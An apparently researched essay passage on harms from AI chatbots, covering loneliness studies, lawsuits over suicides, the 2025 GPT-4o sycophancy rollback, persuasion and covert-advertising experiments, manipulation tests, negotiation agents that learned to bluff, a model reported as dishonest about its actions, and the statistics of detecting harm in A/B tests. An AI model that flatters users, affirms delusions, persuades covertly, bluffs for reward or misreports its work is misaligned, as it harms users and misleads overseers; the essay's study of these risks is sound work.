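Several studies found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which AI companions eased loneliness, both right after a conversation and over a week. They eased it more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, students given a wellness companion reported better emotional health and general wellbeing than students not given one. However, another study found that texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned person, though the human pairs had briefly met beforehand.

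These results conflict less than they seem to, because each trial compares the chatbot with something different. A companion can be better than a video for someone who has no one to talk to that evening. Zhao and colleagues studied people who used AI for errands and could often have asked relatives or coworkers instead. Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so any benefit shared by both would not appear as a difference.

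A companion may also relieve loneliness on the day it is used but add to it over a year. None of these trials lasted longer than six weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, more than once, and found that sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This is consistent with long-term harm, but people who are losing touch with their friends may also be more likely to keep using a companion.

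### False beliefs, broken relationships and lost money

No trial has tested whether chatbots cause people to lose their savings or their marriages. The largest body of evidence is Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude. Besides rating the risk in each conversation, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in 1.5 million) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270 in 1.5 million).

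The false beliefs included ideas about conspiracies by the police or intelligence agencies, vast property fraud, and the hidden feelings of people the users were in love with. Some users acted on these beliefs by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. The consequences that appear in the conversations include lost money, damaged relationships and legal trouble.

People who had sent messages that Claude drafted often regretted it at once and could at least apologise, though that didn't always work. But most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it. A belief is in principle easier to reverse than a divorce, but the person who holds it has no reason to try to change it, and may treat anyone who offers help as part of the conspiracy.

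These rates could be wrong in either direction. A language model classified each conversation in isolation, with no way to check whether a user really lost the money and no reliable way to tell whether a delusion began before the conversation. On the other hand, many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice never return to say so, and Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably too low for that reason.

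Even low rates of harm can affect many people. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, and 300,000 would involve a user in a severely vulnerable state. The risk is concentrated in some subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

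In the study's cases of strong dependence, some users asked what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. In roughly a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance on Claude, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. The logs can't show whether the loss of support caused the reliance or resulted from it.

### Deaths, delusions and the courts

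The claims about deaths come mainly from lawsuits against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in spring 2025, filed the first suit. They allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from the people close to him and became his "suicide coach" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). But a chatbot can recommend help in one reply and undermine that advice in the next, so the number of referrals doesn't settle whether ChatGPT caused the death.

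In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a report on a father who alleges that the chatbot's dark philosophical discussions led his 15-year-old son to take his own life.

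In April 2026, a federal judge declined to pause a case about ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, because the state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). On 14 October, eight state attorneys general announced their own suits. Many of the accusations resemble those Meta settled in August (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). In an earlier case against Character.AI, the judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that free-speech law protects what a chatbot writes.

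None of these rulings establishes that a chatbot caused a death, because they all concern procedure or which claims may go forward. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* presents the question of whether the law can hold the company responsible at all as still open. Even a verdict would decide only what happened to one person, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of how often chatbots contribute to a suicide or how often they talk somebody out of one.

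### Why a satisfied user proves little

A company might hope that users would notice and complain if its chatbot were bad for them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this. The researchers gave each of 24 people who were new to machine learning two faulty programs to repair, with a different chatbot for each program. One chatbot went along with the user's mistaken ideas about what was wrong, and the other corrected them. When a user had no mistaken ideas, the two chatbots were meant to behave alike.

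People achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, a gain not statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. When the researchers asked what differences they had noticed, 12 of the 24 said none, five mentioned differences such as formatting or tone, and only seven described anything like excessive agreement.

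Participants were partly aware of the result. They felt they had improved the program more with the correcting chatbot, and that it had offered them more alternatives. But several blamed themselves for the difference. One thought the agreeable chatbot had done badly because their own questions were uninformed. Users' ratings of a chatbot will not reflect failures that they blame on their own ignorance.

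That study was small, with 24 people doing a short task, and some users do notice sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on posts and comments from a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Users there described giving the chatbot deliberately bad business ideas to see if it would object, or asking a rival product the same question. These tests work, but mostly for people who are already suspicious and know enough to recognise a bad answer. The researchers also searched for words such as "flattery", so their material would include few people who had never noticed any.

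Users who notice that a chatbot is being agreeable don't always object. Some of the Reddit users, especially isolated or distressed ones, wanted agreement and valued it. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the agreeable one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

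Complaints from users are therefore useful evidence of harm, but a good rating is not evidence that a conversation was safe. Claude's users rated conversations lower when they regretted what they had done, but gave a thumbs-up more often than average when they had come to believe something false.

Surveying people about how they feel is better than counting ratings, but a survey can miss effects that its questions don't cover. The participants who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely without any measurable change in mood. A company that surveyed only their mood would have concluded that the chatbot had no effect on them.

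### Trials or ordinary use

Nobody can attribute a harm to exploration without knowing that the user was part of a trial. Researchers know this about their own experiments, where the harms are mild. Kirk and colleagues gave some people a warm chatbot to learn how it would affect them, which is exploration in the strict sense, and those people became more attached. They had agreed to take part, and the researchers monitored them throughout. Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness in people who had been using a finished product, mostly for work, for at least a month, so their findings concern ordinary use rather than exploration.

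It is harder to tell whether exploration caused the severe cases. Michael Lines, one of the plaintiffs, has bipolar disorder and survived a suicide attempt in spring 2025. His complaint alleges that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, affirmed his belief that he was Jesus, even after he wrote that he feared he was having a delusion. OpenAI said that it was reviewing the filing. Brinsa points out in *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow* that the worst exchanges took place in March, too early to be explained by the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in late April 2025. Lines had also been using GPT-4o since 2024. If his allegations are true, the harm probably came from the ordinary product, although only OpenAI's records could show whether his account was in a test in March.

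The April update itself was closer to a trial. Bo and colleagues recount that OpenAI traced the flattery to a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company released the change, saw its effects and reversed it. This restored the earlier model but could not undo what people had already said or done because of the newer model's praise.

Sharma and colleagues did not compare randomly assigned versions of Claude, so the conversations they studied can't be divided in this way. They found that risky conversations became more common among those users rated, between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. New models came out at about that time, but the mix of people giving ratings may also have changed, and the researchers could not separate these two possible causes.

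Companies that run randomised tests know which version each user had, so they could check whether signs of crisis or dependence were more common with one version than another. Meta's published results for its AI characters include no such comparison.

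## Persuasion, negotiation and price experiments

Campaigns, advertisers and shops want to change people's minds, which the chatbots in those cases mostly had no instructions to do. They can test arguments, offers and prices on people just as the reminders app tests messages.

### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for a set position, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the test, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than people who had no such conversation.

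The researchers then used their results to make models more persuasive. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to move the person's opinion most. With two open models from Meta's Llama family, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The smaller Llama model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o.

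Another method trained the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This had no detectable effect on persuasion but raised accuracy by 4.9 points. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from choosing replies by their predicted effect rather than from training on persuasive conversations.

The biggest shift came from OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, in which the researchers had no part. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not published what it changed in training, so outsiders cannot tell whether users' ratings contributed to the shift.

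Accuracy fell because the models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to rely on facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. By those figures, a person received about twice as many true claims as under other instructions and at least four times as many false ones.

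The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This is only mildly reassuring, because the reward depended on how far people's views moved and not on whether the claims were true. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

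One month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original persuasive effect remained. The model had instructions to persuade but no special training for it, so this follow-up doesn't show how long the effects of a persuasion-trained model last.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to talk about politics with a chatbot, which few people do by choice. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied how much a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot, with web search and a choice of two models, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The researchers chose universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, as the subject because few people have firm views on it and it fits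 into conversations about work and money.

| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on basic income | Unrelated topic |
| Control | 1,106 | No such instruction | Unrelated topic |
| Overt | 632 | No such instruction | Openly argues against the user's view on basic income |

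Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot could add one or two sentences on basic income, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally. After eight weeks, the stealth group's views had moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single overt conversation moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. If the final survey had been a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the overt conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points. The stealth campaign would have shifted it by 1 point, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

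The gap arose partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never came across it. Chances for election persuasion may be rarer still. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

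But rarity explains only part of the difference. Adjusting for the people who never heard the argument roughly doubles the stealth effect, to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of the overt effect. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as users whose conversations offered few, but they were no more persuaded. Sentences naming basic income also totaled a median of only 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 per overt conversation.

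Timing also favours the overt conversation, because the researchers measured its effect as soon as it ended. If that effect faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found, it would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.14 after a month, which would be four times the stealth effect instead of ten. Velez and colleagues had planned a follow-up survey after four more weeks but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, so we don't know how long either effect lasts.

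A hidden slant can evidently persuade people who are already discussing the subject at length. In a side experiment before the main one, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly gave some of them a favourable picture and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

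The stealth chatbot also did not learn, because its instruction stayed the same for all eight weeks. The researchers had refined the wording beforehand to make the chatbot raise the subject often and naturally, but they did not select it for persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model did learn what changes minds, but only from paid participants. Neither experiment shows what a chatbot could do if it kept adjusting its hidden arguments to whatever persuaded its everyday users.

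A company that tried this would risk annoying its customers. The stealth group was slightly more likely than the control group to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, by about 0.1 standard deviations each, although both groups sent similar numbers of messages. Unlike the Reddit users whom other researchers tried to persuade without telling them, these people had consented to a study in which they might meet persuasive material. That warning may have made them more alert than ordinary users would be.

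### Advertisements inside the answer

Shopping gives a chatbot far more chances to persuade than politics does, because the user has asked what to buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed nothing scored zero.

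| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

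Persuasion had a far larger effect than position in the list, which made little difference. The warning and the labels seem to have protected hardly anyone, since the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. Five leading models gave similar results.

Hiding the persuasion made it less effective. For every 100 shoppers, the openly persuasive chatbot made about 61 sponsored sales and drew 22 reports of bias, while the covert one made about 41 sales and drew 15 reports. This suggests that a learning system rewarded only for sales would settle on open persuasion. If the penalty for each report exceeded the reward from about 2.7 sales, the covert version would score higher. A company that penalises its chatbot for complaints might therefore train it to hide its persuasion.

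*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports an experiment with 179 people in which a chatbot worked personalised advertisements into its answers. Even when the chatbot disclosed that it included advertisements, 49% of participants did not notice any. Many noticed that products came up but did not think of this as advertising. People found answers with undisclosed advertisements more credible and helpful than ordinary ones, but they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when it disclosed the advertisements. Tang and Shin (2026) report in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that many participants also said the AI had affected their decisions.

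A company in this position has an incentive not to disclose its advertisements, because an A/B test that measured how helpful people found the answers would favour the undisclosed ones.

### Steering people towards bad options

The sponsored books were a random selection, so they were about as good as the others. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, instead studied choices with a right answer. They gave 233 people invented financial and emotional dilemmas, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial dilemmas, the harmful options were products that didn't exist, were more than the person needed, or would make them dependent. In the emotional dilemmas, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent, and rated them again.

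In the emotional dilemmas, 42% of responses shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with an agent that had a hidden aim, compared with 13% after one with a neutral agent. In the financial dilemmas, about 60% shifted after a conversation with the hidden-aim agent. For the neutral agent, the paper reports 28% in the results and 36% in the abstract. Giving the agent a list of psychological tactics did not lead to more harmful choices. Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful, including 87% of those who got financial advice from the one without the list.

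The decisions were hypothetical, and people may take more care with their own money. Some participants also shifted with the neutral agent, so manipulation did not cause all of the shifts. But Sabour and colleagues had screened out people whose health conditions might make them vulnerable, which probably made the measured effect smaller than it would be among everyone who asks a chatbot for advice.

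Google DeepMind ran a much larger test of this kind on its Gemini 3 Pro model, with 10,101 people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, such as false promises or invented urgency. It calls the use of such tactics *process harm*, whether or not they work, and a change in belief or behaviour against the person's interests *outcome harm*.

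Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, others talked to one that had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive, and a third group read one-sided information cards. In the conversations about public policy, the first model used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%, yet the two were often about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while maligning other people and making participants doubt their surroundings were associated with more. A monitor that counts manipulative tactics would therefore be a poor way to tell whether people are changing their minds.

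Compared with the cards, the model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version told not to deceive was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing beliefs. Responses in India differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure, so a company that tests a model only on Americans may learn little about its effects elsewhere.

Google DeepMind (2025) had already added a warning threshold for powerful manipulative abilities to its safety rules. The threshold, which Google DeepMind (2026) calls exploratory, covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could cause severe harm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on a newer model, includes an assessment against the threshold and testing by outsiders. The risk also depends on whether a model refuses harmful requests.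 *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports outside tests of persuasion on topics such as radicalisation, in which Gemini 3 Pro went along with almost any request, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never did.

### Agents that learned to bluff

In all these experiments, somebody told the model to persuade or gave it a hidden aim. In an early example from negotiation, a system learned a deceptive tactic from a plain reward. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to divide a few books, hats and balls with a partner by exchanging messages. Each side had its own private values for the items, totalling 10 points for the whole set. If the sides did not agree, both got nothing.

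Agents first learned to imitate several thousand human negotiations. Each then practised against a fixed copy of itself, and its reward was the value of the items it won. Training made everything an agent had said in a negotiation more likely if the deal was good and less likely if it was bad. Some agents came to show interest in an item worth nothing to them, so that they could later give it up as a concession.

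An invented example shows why this pays. Suppose there are one hat, two balls and three books.

| Item | Value to the agent | Value to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Hat | 0 | 4 |
| Each ball | 2 | 3 |
| Each book | 2 | 0 |

If both sides are honest, the agent takes the books, the partner takes the hat, and they get one ball each. The agent has 8 points and the partner 7. Suppose the agent instead happens to open by asking for the hat. The partner, afraid of losing it, may offer both balls in exchange, which gives the agent 10 points and the partner 4. The reward is the same whether the request was a bluff or sincere, so training makes that opening more common.

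Tougher bargaining led to fewer deals with people. The strongest agent, which also looked ahead at how a conversation might end, averaged 8.0 points in the deals it closed with human partners, compared with 6.2 for an agent that only imitated people. But it closed a deal in just 57% of negotiations, compared with 77% for the imitator. Counting failed negotiations as zero, the strongest agent averaged 4.6 points and the imitator 4.7. Practising against a copy of itself had not prepared the agent for people who would rather get nothing than accept a bad offer.

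These were separate negotiations, so they can't show whether a person would deal with a bluffing agent again. Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment gives some idea of how people feel about a deal once they know how it came about. After choosing a book, shoppers could keep it or swap it for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the search engine and the chatbots. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group, which could be chance, and by about 5 points in the three groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. In those three groups, roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their book changed their mind, even in the group that had seen the sponsorship labels all along.

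### Price tests at Instacart

In a price experiment, the seller's reward conflicts directly with the buyer's interest. Suppose a carton of eggs costs a shop $3. At $4, 80 of every 100 shoppers buy it and the shop makes $80. At $5, only 60 buy it, but the shop makes $120. A bandit algorithm that tried both prices would soon charge everyone $5. Sixty shoppers would then pay a dollar more, and 20 who would have bought the eggs at $4 would go without.

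In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative disclosed that Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, was running price tests on its customers. They had asked 437 volunteers in four cities to put the same groceries in their online baskets at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for an item was up to 23% above the lowest. At a Safeway shop in Washington, for example, a dozen eggs cost from $3.99 to $4.79.

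The investigators estimated that such price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. A family would lose that much only if it kept getting the higher prices. If each test sorted shoppers into new groups, most of the differences would even out over a year, but an individual shopper had no way to check this.

Instacart replied that the tests were random and did not use shoppers' personal data. That answers the charge that it was charging particular people more because of who they were. It does not answer the complaint that shoppers were taking part in an experiment without knowing it, and random tests are also how a seller would find out which kinds of shopper will pay more. Reuters reported within days that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the pricing tool. On 22 December, Instacart ended the item price tests on its platform.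 (The $60 million that it agreed to pay the commission that month concerned other matters, including its advertising of free delivery.)

A company that kept records of its tests could refund what each shopper overpaid, but shoppers who read about the tests could still reasonably wonder about every other price in the app.

### Averages, and the people behind them

The stealth group's average shift of 0.05 points on a five-point scale reveals little about how the effect was distributed. Everyone could have moved by 0.05 points, or one person in 40 could have moved by two points, from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree", while nobody else moved. In the first case, the shift would hardly matter to anyone in the group, although Velez and colleagues note that small shifts could decide a close election. In the second, a few people would have changed their minds because of an instruction they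 never saw.

The experiment could easily have missed a strong effect on a small minority. Suppose that 2% of users are highly susceptible, like the gameable users in Williams and colleagues' simulations, and that a hidden campaign moves them by one standard deviation and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is then 0.02 standard deviations. The field experiment's standard error, the typical size of chance variation in its result, was 0.018, so it usually couldn't have distinguished an effect of 0.02 from zero. Velez and colleagues found that people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand moved by 0.060 and the rest by 0.021, but that difference could be due to chance.

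A system can also change someone's answer without harming them. A person who moves 10 points after hearing accurate facts about housing policy may just be better informed. The same shift is more worrying if a third of those facts were wrong, but it would look the same on Hackenburg and colleagues' scale. Salvi and colleagues' chatbot nearly tripled how often shoppers chose sponsored books, but about two-thirds of shoppers preferred a dollar to the book they chose, so many probably didn't care much which book they got. The financial dilemmas did include worse options, but nobody lost any money.

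A price experiment can cost people money without changing what they buy. A shopper who would have bought eggs at $3.99 and instead buys them at $4.79 loses 80 cents. Researchers who recorded only what people bought would find no effect on that shopper.

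## Why product tests miss the harm

A product test can detect only the effects someone chose to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after it did well in the company's tests, including an A/B test on real users. Four days later, the company began to withdraw the update because it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

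### The update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers test many small changes to a model's training separately, then combine the promising ones. Several reward signals guide the training, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

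Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.8. Flattery earns the higher total once ratings make up more than a third of the reward. Suppose three changes each move 15% of the weight from the main signal to signals like users' ratings. Honesty still earns more after one or two of these changes, but flattery earns more after all three.

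Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new version on fixed sets of prompts, ran safety tests, had experienced staff try it, and ran a small A/B test. The safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had told its models to avoid sycophancy but had no launch test for it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

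In the A/B test, people preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back daily. The staff who had tried it were less happy. OpenAI says that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers.

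The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The Decoder (2025) reported that it came without detailed release notes, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, already admitted that the model "glazes too much" (flatters). Users complained at once. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

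That previous version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, but OpenAI didn't want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. In the terms used for the turbine, the company had a backup policy, but it returned the model to a state that nobody had shown to be safe.

### What OpenAI has changed since

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account, it also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to staff's impressions, and let bad behaviour block a launch even when an A/B test looked good. It would sometimes run an opt-in "alpha" trial before a launch, and it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

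OpenAI added sycophancy tests within months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the next major model, gives GPT-5's main version a sycophancy score of 0.052 on fixed prompts, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. Early A/B tests also measured sycophancy, which the earlier A/B test had missed. Sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

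In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard testing before releases. Its report on GPT-5.2 that December included scores for both. By September 2026, the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included long conversations with simulated users who respond to what the model writes. Such tests can catch a model that becomes harmful gradually.

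OpenAI also explains small updates better than it used to. Its February 2026 release notes describe an update that mostly made the model's tone more measured, and an August update to GPT-5.6 came with OpenAI's own safety evaluations.

The clearest sign that behaviour can now block a launch came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead without asking permission. But those faults are likely to annoy users. It isn't clear that OpenAI would also cancel a model that made people come back more often, which is the decision it faced in 2025. It is also unclear whether the alpha trials took place or how much weight OpenAI now gives to long-term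 satisfaction.

### Testing a model on what it was trained to earn

OpenAI had trained the April update partly to earn thumbs-up ratings. The A/B test compared thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies, and usage. A good result showed that the training had worked, but it would have been much the same whether the model had become more helpful or more flattering. Meta could catch version 12 of its AI characters with this kind of test only because people used it less.

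The length of the test probably mattered less here. Users noticed the flattery within two days of everyone getting the update, so a longer test of the same measures might only have confirmed that people kept coming back. Length matters more when measuring how flattery affects people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT's influence on some users lasted for weeks or months. If someone takes six weeks to become convinced that they have made a great discovery, a two-week test ends a month too early, even if it includes the right questions.

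The comparison was also weak because the version already in use was sycophantic too. Such a test can show that the new version flatters more, but it can't reveal a fault that both versions share.

### How many users it takes to see a harm

Suppose that 1% of users come to some particular harm during a test, whichever version they have. A new version raises the rate to 10% among the most vulnerable 2% of users and changes nothing for the rest. The overall rate becomes

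$$0.98 \times 1\% + 0.02 \times 10\% = 1.18\%$$

A tenfold increase for vulnerable people therefore looks like a rise of less than a fifth of a percentage point. To detect a change from a rate $p_1$ to a rate $p_2$, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

users. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the versions don't differ, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so halving it makes the test about four times as large.

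| Who is in the comparison | Harm rate, old version | Harm rate, new version | People needed per group | Additional people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1% | 1.18% | about 52,000 | about 94 |
| Vulnerable users only | 1% | 10% | about 97 | about 9 |

To find 97 vulnerable people, the company needs about 4,850 users in each group, less than a tenth of what the test on everybody requires. The 97 is approximate because the formula works poorly when few people are harmed, and here the expected number is about one in the old group and ten in the new one. A standard correction for small counts raises the 97 to about 118, or 5,900 users per group.

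A large company can easily put 52,000 people in a group, but finding out what happened to each person is difficult. Software counts clicks automatically, but learning whether somebody has lost a friend or stopped sleeping takes a survey or a careful reading of their conversations. A company that could afford to survey 6,000 people might not want to survey 52,000.

Even large tests miss rarer harms. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update raised that share by a tenth, to 0.077%, a test would need about 2.4 million users per group to detect the increase. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so the same increase would mean 56,000 more people showing these possible signs each week.

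This approach does not work for deaths, or for any other event that must never happen, because a test can show a significant difference only after some of those events have occurred. Suppose a chatbot contributes to the death of one user in a million during a test, and a new version doubles the rate. The test would need about 24 million users per group to detect the difference, and by then about 24 additional people would have died.

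### Knowing who is vulnerable

The smaller test works only if the company can identify vulnerable users beforehand. It would have to infer who is isolated, depressed or prone to delusions from people's conversations or histories, and most of those people never agreed to that. The resulting list would also be dangerous, because it would contain the kind of information that let Williams and colleagues' chatbot target gameable users, and an advertiser or an insurer would find it valuable.

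The list would also contain many mistakes. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of vulnerable users and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Of 100,000 users, it would flag 1,600 who are vulnerable and 4,900 who aren't. The test would still need only about 10,000 users per group instead of 52,000. But about three-quarters of the people on the list would be there by mistake, and a company that used the list for anything other than the test could harm them.

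Asking volunteers to answer a confidential questionnaire would be less intrusive, though people in a crisis may be the least likely to volunteer. The 2% in the example isn't an official estimate. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, according to studies, between 5% and 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking, which suggests that vulnerable groups may be larger than companies assume.

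### What would catch more, and what it costs

A *holdout group* is a set of users who stay on an old version for a long time while everyone else gets the updates. It reveals slow effects and small ones that accumulate. Suppose five updates in a row each raise a harm rate by 0.05 percentage points, taking it from 1% to 1.25%. Detecting the first increase alone would take about 640,000 users per group, while comparing users who have had all five updates with users who have had none would take about 28,000 per group.

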